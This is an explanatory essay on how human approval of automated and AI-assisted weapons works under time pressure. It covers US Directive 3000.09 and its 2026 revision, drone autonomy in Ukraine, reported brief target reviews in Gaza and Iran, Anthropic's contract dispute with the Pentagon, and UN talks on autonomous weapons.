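An officer deciding whether to approve a strike suggested by software may have minutes or seconds, sometimes while hundreds of enemy drones are in the air, whereas the Bundestag usually has weeks to consider a mission abroad. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide the first substantial evidence of how human approval works in these conditions.

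A government can abandon human approval of automated weapons by repealing the rule that requires it, or by keeping the rule while officers give each approval less time and thought. The second change is harder for outsiders to detect, because they can seldom see how carefully an officer checked the information on screen before approving.

### What the American directive requires

The most detailed published rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often describe it as requiring a "human in the loop". War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

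US policy controls autonomous weapons mainly through approvals given long before any battle. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The weapon must pass realistic tests. It must also be able to finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from them before continuing.

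Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. Supervised autonomous defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The directive therefore relaxes its requirement where delay would be most dangerous, as German law does in an emergency. Such defences can still kill people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning from Iraq for an enemy missile and killed both airmen. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

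The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, so there is little evidence of how strict it is in practice.

Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The controversies over Gaza and Iran are mostly about this kind of software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

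### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This openly appeals to competitive pressure, but the memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to drop human judgment, and it requires AI systems that people can monitor and correct.

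The update was due on 3 September. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what it should contain, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it on time. The yearly review may matter more than the first update, because officials who reopen a text every year can loosen it in small steps, as the Air Staff did with its bombing rules after 1940, though they could equally tighten it.

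Some members of Congress want to make it harder for the Pentagon to loosen its policy. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could not remove the phrase on its own. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so practice could change a great deal without breaking the law.

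The Pentagon has also been speeding up decisions about which weapons to buy. In October 2026, Hegseth issued a directive that shortens approvals for buying and fielding defences against drones, but not for firing them. A spokesperson said the responsible task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

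### Ukraine: drones that lose their pilot

Pilots steer small attack drones by a video signal that often fails just before impact, either because it is jammed or because the ground blocks it as the drone descends. By 2024 Ukraine was fitting some drones with software that keeps following a target once the pilot has marked it. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Developers and drone units stand to gain from high figures, but even a much smaller improvement would be valuable to an army short of soldiers.

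The pilot still chooses the target, but once the signal fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears or a soldier tries to surrender. Under the American directive, a drone like this would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

Of the three wars, Ukraine offers the best evidence that an enemy's actions reduced human control, though the cause was jamming rather than the enemy's own automation. Armies could also counter jamming without reducing human control. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukraine copied them. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. Both armies cared more about hitting targets than about preserving human judgment, and used whichever method worked.

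It is harder to establish how often drones choose their own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets without a pilot, but Ukraine has reason to stress the danger. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists think armed forces have used such drones in a few cases but not widely. The activists' admission that use is still limited is fairly credible because they want a ban.

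### Gaza: reported reviews of twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the officers understood that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

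At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. This check would catch few errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. Its account conflicts with the officers' over what the software did. Both could be accurate about the review, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they had done. The records that could settle the matter are secret.

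Israel also changed its formal rules. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a much wider range of targets and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. More officers could therefore approve a strike, and if Abraham's sources are right, some of them examined each target very briefly.

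The officers said their own commanders kept demanding more targets. Hamas had no comparable targeting system, so Israel was not trying to keep up with a faster one. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said before the war that an earlier AI system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts used to produce 50 a year. An army that automates its search for targets can overload its reviewers even when its enemy has no such system.

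### Iran: Maven and the school at Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. The version built by the software company Palantir combines many sources of intelligence, suggests targets and helps match them to weapons. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit she studied hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided that work, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision.

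The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that. If 25 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they could have spent 36 minutes on each target, and planners may have approved many targets before the war. Because the United States and Israel began the attack, faster Iranian decisions did not force this pace on them.

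One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Officials may prefer to blame software, and Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault.

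More than one of these explanations could be true. Early press reports said that the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. If the targeting data still listed it as part of the base, an officer who checked Maven's suggestion against the same data would have approved the strike. Human approval would have helped only if the officer had newer information and time to consult it. In 2025 the Pentagon had moved to close the office that helped commanders reduce civilian deaths, which probably made such checks less likely.

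Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Even if a person approved the strike, that would not show how much the person relied on the software.

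### Rules repealed and rules worn down

| War | What a person decides | Known change in the formal rule | Main pressure on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Which target the drone should follow | None established | Jamming, which cuts off the pilot |
| Gaza | Whether to strike a suggested target | More officers could approve strikes, and at greater risk to civilians | Israeli commanders' demand for targets |
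| Iran | Whether to strike a suggested target | None established; the Pentagon's update order came after the strikes | The pace of the American and Israeli attack |

None of the three wars clearly shows a state dropping human approval because its rival had automated. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because governments rarely publish their rules for approving strikes and almost never publish how long approvals take.

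Governments can also repeal a rule for domestic political reasons, even when the enemy has not become more capable. In February 2025 Hegseth relaxed limits that had required White House approval for many strikes outside recognized war zones. Trump had loosened similar limits in his first term, and Joe Biden had then tightened them. The presidency changed hands between these decisions, but the militant groups targeted by the strikes had not become much faster or more numerous.

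To tell whether a rule is weakening, investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected, and whether they used information the software lacked. A low rejection rate alone would not be enough, because it could mean either that the suggestions were good or that nobody was really checking them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses its product. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for national defence, but current AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

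The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and argued that a private company should not decide what the military could lawfully do. Emil Michael, who oversaw its technology, added that the United States had to be ready for what China was doing. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and by April two federal courts had disagreed on whether the government's measures could stay in effect while the cases continued.

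Anthropic kept its limit but lost much of its ability to impose it on the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Under the published terms, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This is probably a weaker limit than Anthropic's, since Directive 3000.09 calls only for "appropriate" human judgment. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so a later revision of the directive would not loosen the limit.

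The June memorandum went further by requiring the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or significantly alter a military AI system without federal approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. There is a serious argument for limiting companies' control, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. But this also removes a check on the Pentagon that did not depend on its own restraint. China's progress was part of the Pentagon's case, but the dispute was mainly about whether the government or the company should set the limit.

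### Attempts to make approval reciprocal

An enemy can rarely see who approved a strike, so a mutual promise of human control is hard to enforce. The United States and China still made one in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account afterward. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It does not mention software that warns of an attack or advises a leader how to respond, though such software could influence the decision.

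Governments are more tempted to loosen human control over conventional weapons than over nuclear ones. At a February 2026 conference in Spain on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but not wanting to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

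The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)).

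Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a firm commitment to a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m., the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies also reported a weakened agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding. States gave themselves until 2028 to finish the text.

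Supporters may now try to negotiate outside the Convention, as the campaign against landmines did, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to join the resulting treaty.

Supporters of a ban would also have to agree on what to prohibit. Australia's military partners alone have three different policy formulas on human judgment, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a simpler rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Even under that rule, soldiers attacked by a drone would find it hard to tell whether a pilot had chosen them as targets.
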